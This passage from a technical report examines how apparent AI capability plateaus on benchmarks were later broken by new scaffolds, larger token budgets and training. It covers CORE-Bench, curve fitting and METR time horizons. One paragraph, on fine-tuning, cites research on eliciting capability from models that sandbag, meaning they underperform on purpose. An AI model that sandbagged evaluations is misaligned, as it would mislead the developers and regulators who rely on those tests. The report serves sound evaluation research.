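# Apparent AI capability plateaus overturned by new prompting, scaffolding or training techniques

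## What a capability plateau is and what can change it

A capability plateau is a range over which giving an AI model more of some input, such as size, computing time or attempts, barely raises its score on a test. Developers, governments and forecasters use curves of score against input to judge how far a kind of system can go, and a flat stretch can lead them to conclude that the system has reached its limit. That conclusion has been wrong several times, although other plateaus have held. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) extrapolated from the models of the day that 40% accuracy on competition mathematics would take around 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but far smaller models have since passed that score.

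A model's ceiling is the highest score it could reach, however anyone used it. Nobody observes a ceiling directly. A plateau is evidence about the ceiling, and the strength of that evidence depends on what evaluators kept fixed across their measurements.

### How a model gets a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial, and the logic that marks the result a grader. The score is usually the share of tasks passed, averaged over several trials because a model's output varies from run to run.

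GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, is among the simplest benchmarks to run. The evaluator puts each question into a prompt template, sends it to the model, and uses a short program to extract the answer letter from the reply. Yet Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists four widely used code libraries that each use a different template. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the amount of randomness for one open model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread is within chance, because with so few questions a single run at 77% has a standard error of about three points. A two-point change on a test of this size is therefore too small to show whether a curve is flat or rising.

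How a model is used matters far more when the task takes many steps. Such tests need a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and see results. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software and the projects' own tests check the repair, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on the same general-assistant tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points on the harder level, while GPT-5.5's varied by only 6. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14. The baseline scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the gap can't be attributed to planning style alone.

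So a score measures a model together with the way it is used. CORE-Bench shows how badly a reader can go wrong by ignoring how the model was used. The benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code, and the team that runs it had tested every model with one standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. In December 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini tried Claude models with a different scaffold, Claude Code. The team checked his results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, and the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists the same figures.

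| Model | Released | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42% | 78% |

CORE-Agent scores, plotted by release date, stop rising in August and then fall. From the earlier Opus model to the later one, the score fell 9 points with CORE-Agent but rose 36 with Claude Code. The team does not know why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

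In this report, a technique is whichever way of using or training a model stayed fixed while someone measured the curve. CORE-Agent is one example. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, compute or fine-tuning (a short round of further training).

### The axes along which curves go flat

People report plateaus along at least six axes, and each one freezes something different.

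| Axis | What grows | What usually stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Number of parameters | Training method, prompt, test |
| Training compute | Arithmetic spent on training | Training method, prompt, test |
| Tokens per task | Text the model may read and write before it must stop | Model, scaffold, tools |
| Number of attempts | Tries at the same task | Model, prompt, rule for choosing or crediting an answer |
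| Hours of elicitation | Engineers' time on prompts and scaffolds | Model, and the range of methods the team thinks of |
| Release date | Everything that a developer improves between models | Test, and often the scaffold and token budget |

A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of one. A token budget is the number of tokens a model may read and write on one task before the test stops it.

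How flat is flat? McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give an explicit rule for the token axis. They take the score y at the largest budget they tried (the cap) and at half of it, and compute

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

which is the rate of improvement in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Below 1 they call the remaining growth weak. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve counts as flat when the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. That is a strict rule, and a fragile one on small tests. Their FrontierMath sample had 12 problems with five runs each per condition, so one extra success in the last doubling adds 1.7 points and turns a flat curve into a rising one.

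A benchmark score can level off as the token budget grows but still improve over repeated submissions. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations marked against doctors' criteria, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million and gained 0.3 points on average. All six models had levelled off within the usual budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. HealthBench scores rose by about 14 points between a model's first submission and the best of its later ones, though some of that gain comes from the rule that credits the best submission, because models often wrote a good answer and then a worse one.

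Time spent on elicitation gets less attention than the other axes, perhaps because few teams log it. Starace notes that METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the others. Starace also cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

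Most people who say that AI has stalled are thinking of capability plotted against release date, which obscures more than the other axes do. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tracks the time horizon of successive models on security tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with 80% probability. For models of the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the smaller budget understated their ability more than it did that of older models.

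### Four causes of a flat curve

People usually first suspect that a plateau reflects a limit of the model, meaning that it lacks something no prompt, tool or budget can supply. This cause is also the hardest to establish, because it requires ruling out all the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have reached such a limit on The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack in 32 steps. Its performance levelled off well before the 100-million-token cap, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. Three of the other four models were still improving at the cap under nearly the same conditions, so the test itself probably didn't cause the plateau. A scaffold better suited to Sonnet 4.5 might still have helped it complete more steps.

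A limit of the technique looks the same on the graph. The model could do more than the fixed way of using it allows, as with Opus 4.5 inside CORE-Agent. A different method will then help where more of the same input will not.

Sometimes a run ends because it reaches a limit set by the test, such as a token budget, a cap on the number of turns or a time limit. These limits affect the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. Runs can also end by accident. Anthropic found that up to 6% of tasks were failing in its runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, because of errors in the computing cluster, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. Its setup killed a task's container as soon as the container exceeded its allotted resources.

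The last cause is a scale that cannot register change. Near the top of a benchmark few unsolved tasks remain, so a large improvement in the model raises the score only slightly. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives a rough estimate of this effect, using a toy model that converts scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines a model's place on the index to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% determines it only to within 4. Faulty marking has a similar effect at any score level. After the CORE-Bench team corrected the marks on eight tasks and dropped one that had become impossible, Opus 4.5's score rose from 78% to 95%. Its original score was 42%, which means the scaffold had lowered it by 36 points and the marking by another 17. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails the same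 task a hundred times in a row, the task is more likely to be broken than the model incapable.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturated benchmarks from stagnated ones. A benchmark is saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best score the test allows. It is stagnated when they are indistinguishable at some lower level, in which case a new kind of model or a better evaluation may separate them again. The paper reports saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. Its index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the expected noise, and uses the best score so far in place of the maximum possible score. Five models clustered around 30% can therefore get the same index value as five clustered around 95%, so the level of their scores has to be checked separately.

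### Techniques, and whether the model is still the same one

Several kinds of technique have broken plateaus. In written reasoning, or chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. With repeated attempts, the evaluator samples many answers and selects one, either by majority voting (taking the most common answer) or with a program that checks them. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Tools and scaffolds give the model a calculator, a browser or a command line and let it act on the results. Fine-tuning trains the model a little further on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards it when an automatic check finds its answer correct.

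Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure the gains from such techniques in a common unit. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with the technique, and a model without it would need compute C′ to match that score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. They estimated a gain of more than 9 for written reasoning on many benchmarks. Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions gave a gain of more than 26 on one mathematics test, at 200 times the running cost. They worked from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single estimate, and the models are now old. The orders of magnitude are still informative, because a gain of 9 means the technique helps as much as nine times the training compute would, without a new large training run.

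Prompts, extra attempts, tools and bigger budgets can raise a model's score without changing its parameters. When one of them does, the earlier score was too low a measure of what the model could do. For example, Opus 4.5 could already reproduce most of the CORE-Bench papers when it scored 42%.

Training makes a new model, so even if the new model does better, the old measurement may have been right for the old one. In the FrontierMath runs by McFadyen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off at smaller budgets, while later models mostly kept improving as the budget grew. These results suggest that the early plateau was not a limit on AI in general, but they don't show that Opus 4 could have done better.

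Fine-tuning is hard to place in this distinction because it changes the model's parameters but may teach it very little. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) deals with models that underperform on purpose or by design, and treats fine-tuning on a small number of correct demonstrations as a strong way to recover the hidden ability. A handful of examples cannot teach organic chemistry, so a model that answers chemistry questions well after seeing them very probably knew the chemistry already. This inference gets weaker as training gets longer, and after a large reinforcement learning run, showing whether the model already had the skill requires separate evidence.

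### Why a false limit is costly

Companies and regulators make decisions based on these tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. Nine define capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, but only seven commit to evaluations that try to draw out a model's full capabilities. In the EU, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, calls for a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market, and for lighter tests at trigger points during development and after release. It asks developers to consider the software that others may foreseeably build around the model and the computing power available to run it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous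 Capability Evaluations* (2025), the chapter's methods for drawing out capabilities include test-time compute, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

A finding that a model cannot do something dangerous may remain in use for months while people outside the company improve their prompts and scaffolds and the price of tokens falls. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, so many more people can afford to fine-tune a model than to train one. They propose a safety buffer, in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one evaluators consider hazardous.

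Academic papers have the same problem and receive less scrutiny. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. The typical paper tested a model that trailed the best one available at the time by more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet trails Claude Opus 4.5. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21% disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. About half of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general, and a clinician or policymaker who reads "AI cannot do this" cannot tell which undisclosed settings were used. *Frontier Lag* did not rerun any of the tests, so the audit does not show how many of the negative findings a current model, properly used, would overturn.

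## What a fitted curve can and cannot say about a ceiling

Analysts usually estimate the limit by fitting a curve that rises and then levels off. The height at which it levels off is called the fitted ceiling. Fitting software reports this height with an error bar, so readers easily mistake it for a measurement of what the model could reach. Scores from early in the rise contain almost no information about the ceiling, while later scores determine it well, but only for the technique that produced them.

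### The logistic curve

Most such fits use the logistic curve, also called a sigmoid:

y = L / (1 + exp(−k(x − x₀)))

Here y is the score and x is the input, often on a logarithmic scale, so one step along x might mean ten times as much training compute. L is the fitted ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The midpoint x₀ is where the score equals half of L. It is also the inflection point, where the gain from each step stops growing and starts shrinking. The steepness k sets how quickly the score rises. Going from 10% to 90% of L takes about 4.4/k steps, or 2.2 steps when k is 2.

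Fitting software searches for the values of L, k and x₀ that bring the curve closest to the measured scores. It returns a value for all three even when the data barely constrain one of them. People fit logistic curves to scores plotted against model size, release date or, within a single reinforcement-learning run, training compute.

### Early scores leave the limit open

Two models' scores could rise with the same steepness, k = 2, but level off at 30% for the first model and 90% for the second. The second model's curve would have a slightly later midpoint.

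| x | L = 0.30, x₀ = 3 | L = 0.90, x₀ = 3.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 26.4% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 29.5% | 85.3% |
| 6 | 29.9% | 89.3% |

Suppose the evaluators have reached x = 2 on a test of 100 items. Scores there are near 4%, with a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the two curves differ by only 0.3 points, so telling them apart would take roughly 15,000 items. At x = 3 the gap is 7.5 points, about two standard errors. At x = 4 it is large enough to see without a statistical test.

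The algebra shows why. Well below the midpoint, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula reduces to

y ≈ L · exp(−kx₀) · exp(kx)

The limit L and the midpoint x₀ now enter only through the product L · exp(−kx₀). Tripling L and moving the midpoint to the right by ln 3 / k (0.55 steps here) gives the same early scores, so a low ceiling reached soon and a high ceiling reached later fit those data equally well.

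A fitted ceiling means little until the scores have clearly passed the curve's midpoint, but the analyst has to estimate that midpoint from the same fit. If noise makes the last two or three scores low, the software will put the midpoint just before them and report a ceiling not far above them.

### Late scores fix the limit of one technique

Now suppose the 30% curve is the true one and the evaluators continue to x = 6, recording 26.4%, 29.5% and 29.9% at the last three steps. With 1,000 items per step, and with k and x₀ already known, the 95% interval for L is about 28% to 32%. This estimate is good enough to conclude that more of the same input will not take this model, used this way, to 40%.

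But consider two worlds in which the evaluators could be living. In one, no prompt, tool or training method does any better. In the other, a scaffold that nobody has written yet would take scores to 90%. Since nobody has used that scaffold in either world, the evaluators record the same three scores in both. Bayes' rule says how far evidence should move an opinion:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(scores | a better technique exists) / P(scores | none exists)

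The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, and here it is exactly 1. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that an undiscovered better technique existed before seeing the plateau should still think 40% afterwards. Testing on more items shrinks the error bar around 30% but does not change the ratio. The error bar covers only sampling noise, assuming a particular curve shape and a single fixed technique.

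On CORE-Bench, for example, Opus 4.5 did better inside Claude Code than inside CORE-Agent, and no number of reruns inside CORE-Agent would have shown how much better.

A regime change is a new technique that puts scores on a different curve, so that the old fit no longer applies. The old fit may still be correct for the old technique, so checking it more carefully gives no warning of the change. Evidence of a coming regime change has to come from elsewhere, such as attempts at other techniques. Suppose there is an even chance that a better technique exists, and that each serious attempt would have a one-in-four chance of finding it if it did. After five independent attempts that all fail, the chance that a better technique exists falls to about 19%. The assumption of independence is weak, because teams tend to try the same few things.

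### Curves with more than one bend

A logistic curve can bend towards a plateau only once. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a form that can bend as often as the data require. On logarithmic axes, and leaving aside any final plateau, it is a chain of straight segments with smooth joints, or breaks. For an error rate y and an input x, the formula is

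y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

The constant a is the level the error eventually approaches, and b and c₀ give the height and slope of the first segment. Each break has a location dᵢ, a change of slope cᵢ and a sharpness fᵢ. Caballero and colleagues fitted this form to a wide range of published curves, including some where performance got worse before it improved and others where arithmetic ability appeared suddenly. The form usually extrapolated to larger scales better than simpler formulas did.

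The broken law is useful when measurements already extend past a flat stretch. It can represent both the plateau and the rise that follows, and give a sensible slope for what comes next, whereas a logistic curve can account for that pattern only as noise. It does not help if the data end on the plateau, because, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, no known method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the last point. Each break also adds three parameters, so a curve with two breaks has nine, which is enough to fit almost any dozen points.

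The formula also doesn't account for changes in technique, and better statistics would not fix that. A break in the formula happens at some value of x, as the input grows and the technique stays the same. When Carlini changed the scaffold on CORE-Bench, the model was no larger or newer, so x had not changed.

*Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Sood and Tellis, 2005) examined the performance histories of 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory, monitors and printers. Performance mostly rose in irregular steps, with long periods of no improvement followed by jumps. These histories did not support a single S-curve, which people often justify by saying that technologies generally develop that way. An analyst who fitted an S-curve during one of the flat periods would have wrongly concluded that the technology was mature. The sample is small and includes no language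 models, but it gives reason not to presume that a flat period is usually the last one.

### METR's time horizon

Scores in percent have to level off eventually because they cannot pass 100%. If the question is whether AI progress itself is levelling off, it helps to have a measure with no built-in top, and the best known is the time horizon published by METR. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled contractors first attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. A model then makes six independent runs at every task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, this time with task length as the input:

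p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. This curve describes a single model, and a curve of horizons against release dates is fitted separately afterwards.

The fitted curve put GPT-5's success rate at 50% for tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chances varied widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

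The human times are rougher than the formula suggests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Contractors typically made about four attempts at a task, and for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human times and used an expert's value instead. The paper also uses the data to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere the line is close to straight. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

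In its original paper, published in March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR rejects a logistic curve for this trend because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. It adds that the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so, as with the two imaginary models above, small differences in the data give "wildly different asymptotes".

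### A sigmoid through the horizons

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a sigmoid to horizon against release date and put the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had reported that such a fit puts the inflection far in the future. The paper used the 15 models that METR had marked as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

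They also offered a reason to expect a plateau, which a fit alone cannot supply. In their account, bigger models and more data drove the early growth until the cost of scaling became prohibitive. Training models to reason, which began publicly with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, then took over. They write the horizon as a product:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

In this formula, d is the release date, b is the ability of the base model, and r is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for a model without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. In the version they favour, b and r are each sigmoids in time. The factors multiply because reasoning adds little to a weak base model and a lot to a strong one. The fit put the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026, then four months away.

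Their theorem covers a simplified version with n technologies in a row. Each one follows the same sigmoid, and each has its inflection α time units after the one before, with α at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − nα)

Up to time zero, before any technology has reached its inflection, f grows roughly like exp(nx), which is an ordinary exponential. After the last inflection, f stays between 1/4 and 1, so progress is over apart from a factor of four at most. In between,

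f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(n − x/α)²)

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives a growth rate of n − x/α. The rate starts at n and drops by one each time another technology passes its inflection point, until all of them have. With many technologies the drop is gradual, so a short stretch of the curve looks close to exponential.

The proof is sound, but it assumes a fixed number of technologies, n. If somebody invents another, the plateau moves. Ge and colleagues accept this, writing that the model has a built-in plateau unless a significant breakthrough happens, and that forecasting a breakthrough requires knowledge of the field. They and their critics agree on this central point more than the titles suggest. METR's extrapolation assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving at the old rate, while Ge and colleagues' extrapolation assumes that they will stop. The horizons up to November 2025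 are not enough to tell which assumption is right.

They give other serious caveats. They judged every curve on the data used to fit it, because 15 points were too few to hold any out for testing. Their two-component model has more parameters than METR's straight line, and they call the multiplicative assumption plausible but unvalidated. They say that continued exponential growth remains plausible, and that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

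Ge and colleagues compare the curves by squared error in the horizon itself, and the simple sigmoid fits best by a wide margin. Its typical miss is about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential and 14 for the two-component model. But only the simple sigmoid was fitted to minimise that error, whereas METR minimises error in the logarithm of the horizon, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. Measuring error in minutes also gives the early models almost no influence on the curve, because a 5-minute miss counts the same for GPT-4, whose whole horizon was about 5 minutes, as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was nearly 3 hours. The last handful of models therefore determine the curve's shape, and only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed inflection.

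### The implied ceiling and what came after it

The preprint dates the inflection to 6 June 2025 but does not give the limit, L. A logistic curve reaches half its limit at the inflection, so L is twice the horizon on that date. On METR's original task suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes when it came out in mid-April, and Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in early July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of 206 minutes, or roughly three and a half hours.

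This figure depends on the shape of the curve. The Gompertz curve, a common asymmetrical S-curve, has its inflection at 37% of the limit instead of 50%, so the same inflection would imply a ceiling of 4 hours 40 minutes.

METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. Most of the leading models had longer horizons on the new version, so a fair comparison needs a separate ceiling for each suite. For the new suite, a line between o3 and GPT-5 gives a horizon of 163 minutes on 6 June 2025 and a ceiling of twice that, about 5 hours 26 minutes. This ceiling is the original claim converted to the new suite, not a new fit.

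| Model | Released | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 49 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 53 min | 3 h 57 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 11 h 59 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | – | probably at least 16 h |
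| *Implied ceiling* | | *about 3 h 26 min* | *about 5 h 26 min* |

The most informative row is Opus 4.5. Anthropic released it in the same month as the last model in the fit, and METR added it to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. On the original suite, so with no change of tasks, its horizon was 40% above the implied ceiling and only minutes above the Gompertz figure. The horizon grew by 35 minutes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which looks like flattening, but it grew by two and a half hours from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, over almost the same period. Whether the series had an inflection therefore depended on which November model the analyst included last.

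Opus 4.6 went further, to about 12 hours, more than twice the converted ceiling. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR warns against taking that number literally and gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is just under the converted ceiling, so this measurement alone does not rule the ceiling out. The interval is so wide because the model solved most of the tasks in the suite, leaving few to show where its success rate falls to half.

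The count of solved tasks is easier to interpret. The suite had 19 tasks with estimated human times above 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. A model with a horizon of three and a half hours should fail most of its runs on tasks that long, but it could still solve a task once in six runs, so the count supports the higher estimate without proving it. In January, Cotra had forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought that was far too low and guessed more than 100 hours.

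METR has measured seven models released from December 2025 to June 2026, from three developers, and all seven have estimates above the converted ceiling. A single estimate with a wide interval could be above it by chance. The errors in the seven estimates are not independent, because the estimates rely on the same few long tasks, but a true plateau at five and a half hours would still be hard to reconcile with all seven.

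Growth did not slow either. From o3 to Opus 4.6, the horizon on the revised suite grew almost sixfold in under ten months, doubling about every four months. METR's January revision gave a similar doubling time, 131 days, for all models since 2023. After a logistic inflection, the doubling time should lengthen quickly, and once the horizon passes half of L, it cannot double again.

Errors in the human times do not explain the fit's failure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis from late November, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final estimates. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%, but no variation moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies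 every horizon by the same factor also multiplies the implied ceiling by that factor, so Opus 4.6 would still be at about twice the ceiling. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger contractors, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time. The unequal steps that Nguyen and Fithian found also matter little here, because the comparison is entirely above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

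The two-component model did somewhat better than the single sigmoid. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattened only afterwards. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have given about 6 hours by that July on the original suite, or about 8 on the revised one. Opus 4.6 had passed those levels in February, so the two-component and exponential forecasts were both too low. The two-component model predicts a plateau in the second half of 2026, so the spring measurements are not evidence against that plateau. The limited evidence from the autumn, however, suggests that progress has continued. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that public models are still getting better quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that measuring them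 is getting harder.

Nobody can show from the horizons that a new technique caused a regime change by lifting the models off the old curve. Developers change many things at once between releases and publish little about any of them. Elicitation also varied along with the models, because METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each one on a small set of practice tasks and checks afterwards that the token budget was large enough. The simpler explanation is that the data were never enough to determine the ceiling L. A model from the same month had already passed the fitted ceiling, so overturning it did not require a breakthrough.

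### Horizons on benchmarks and in real work

Some critics think the horizons themselves are inflated. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. Ramez Naam reconstructs an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September 2026 from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He says this is 133 times the central estimate for research work inside OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, so those estimates are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

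Part of the gap comes from the reconstruction, because METR did not measure those models at 26.7 hours. The longest 80% horizon on its chart in May was 3 hours 6 minutes, for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That is still some 15 times the OpenAI figure, even though the model is older. Another part comes from the tasks, as METR largely concedes. Its tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, while most real work depends on context and on other people. In its own studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The contractors had no background in the projects, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and somebody who knew the code would need less time.

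Naam's objection is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of a professional's work. It gives little support to the fitted ceiling, because Ge and colleagues fitted METR's benchmark horizons, and those horizons exceeded the limit. Horizons could also be lower in real work and still grow steadily. Naam reports that the horizon inside OpenAI grew between June and October, though much more slowly than in the forecasts he criticises.

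METR's chart now has a flat stretch too. METR measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, then Mythos Preview at 16 or more, then GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, at 11 hours 18 minutes. A sigmoid fitted to those points could give a new ceiling of roughly 13 to 19 hours. Because METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, that ceiling could easily reflect the limits of the tasks rather than the models.

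## Checking whether the test itself caused the plateau

A test can cut a run short, set a task that has no solution, or mark results too coarsely to show progress. Any of these will flatten a curve, whatever the model could have done. Evaluators should look for these problems first because they are the easiest to check. Many show up in the logs of existing runs, and most of the rest can be checked by rerunning the test with a larger budget, without inventing a better prompt or scaffold.

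### Larger token budgets

McFadyen and colleagues raised token budgets far beyond the usual limits on seven benchmarks. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on tests of software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For two sets of cyberattack tasks, they reused earlier AISI runs, which brought the total to 12 models. The caps ranged from 5 million tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones.

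Two other changes helped the models use the extra tokens. A model can read only so much text at once, so when a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised its earlier work and continued from the summary (context compaction). Models could also submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, models received no feedback except a note that their answer had been saved. In the other half, they received oracle feedback, which told them whether each answer was correct, and a fully correct answer ended the run. In both conditions, three equivalent answers in a row ended the run.

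Their measure of remaining growth, g, is the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase in tokens, and a curve counts as flat if g is below 1. Suppose a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 41.5% at a cap of 10 million. Then g = 1.5 / log₁₀ 2, or about 5, so the curve is still rising, although many people looking at a graph of it would call it flat.

The last column below similarly divides each of the study's average gains by the whole extension of the budget, which puts them on a common scale. The result is a rough guide to the slope, not g at the cap.

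| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

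Terminal-Bench's raw gain was nearly as small as that of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software tasks. It is weaker evidence of a plateau, though, because Terminal-Bench's budget had grown by only about a third and all six models were still above the threshold at the cap. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread in gains was almost as large as the average gain.

All ten models that AISI ran on 71 short hacking challenges were also still improving at 50 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off between the usual budget and the cap, and only Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving at the cap. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. Claude Mythos Preview levelled off on The Last Ones, but at a high completion rate, so its plateau is very different from Sonnet 4.5's much lower one.

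The logs also record why each run stopped. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. A bigger budget would not have helped those runs, but the stopping rule was also part of the test, and it may have prevented a model from giving a different answer on the fourth submission. On Terminal-Bench, 34% of runs ran out of tokens, which is consistent with the rising curves.

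Even if a score stops rising as a single run gets longer, it may rise when the same number of tokens is split among several attempts. McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total token budget among ten separate attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt got it right. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath it rose by less than 3 points.

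### What oracle feedback adds

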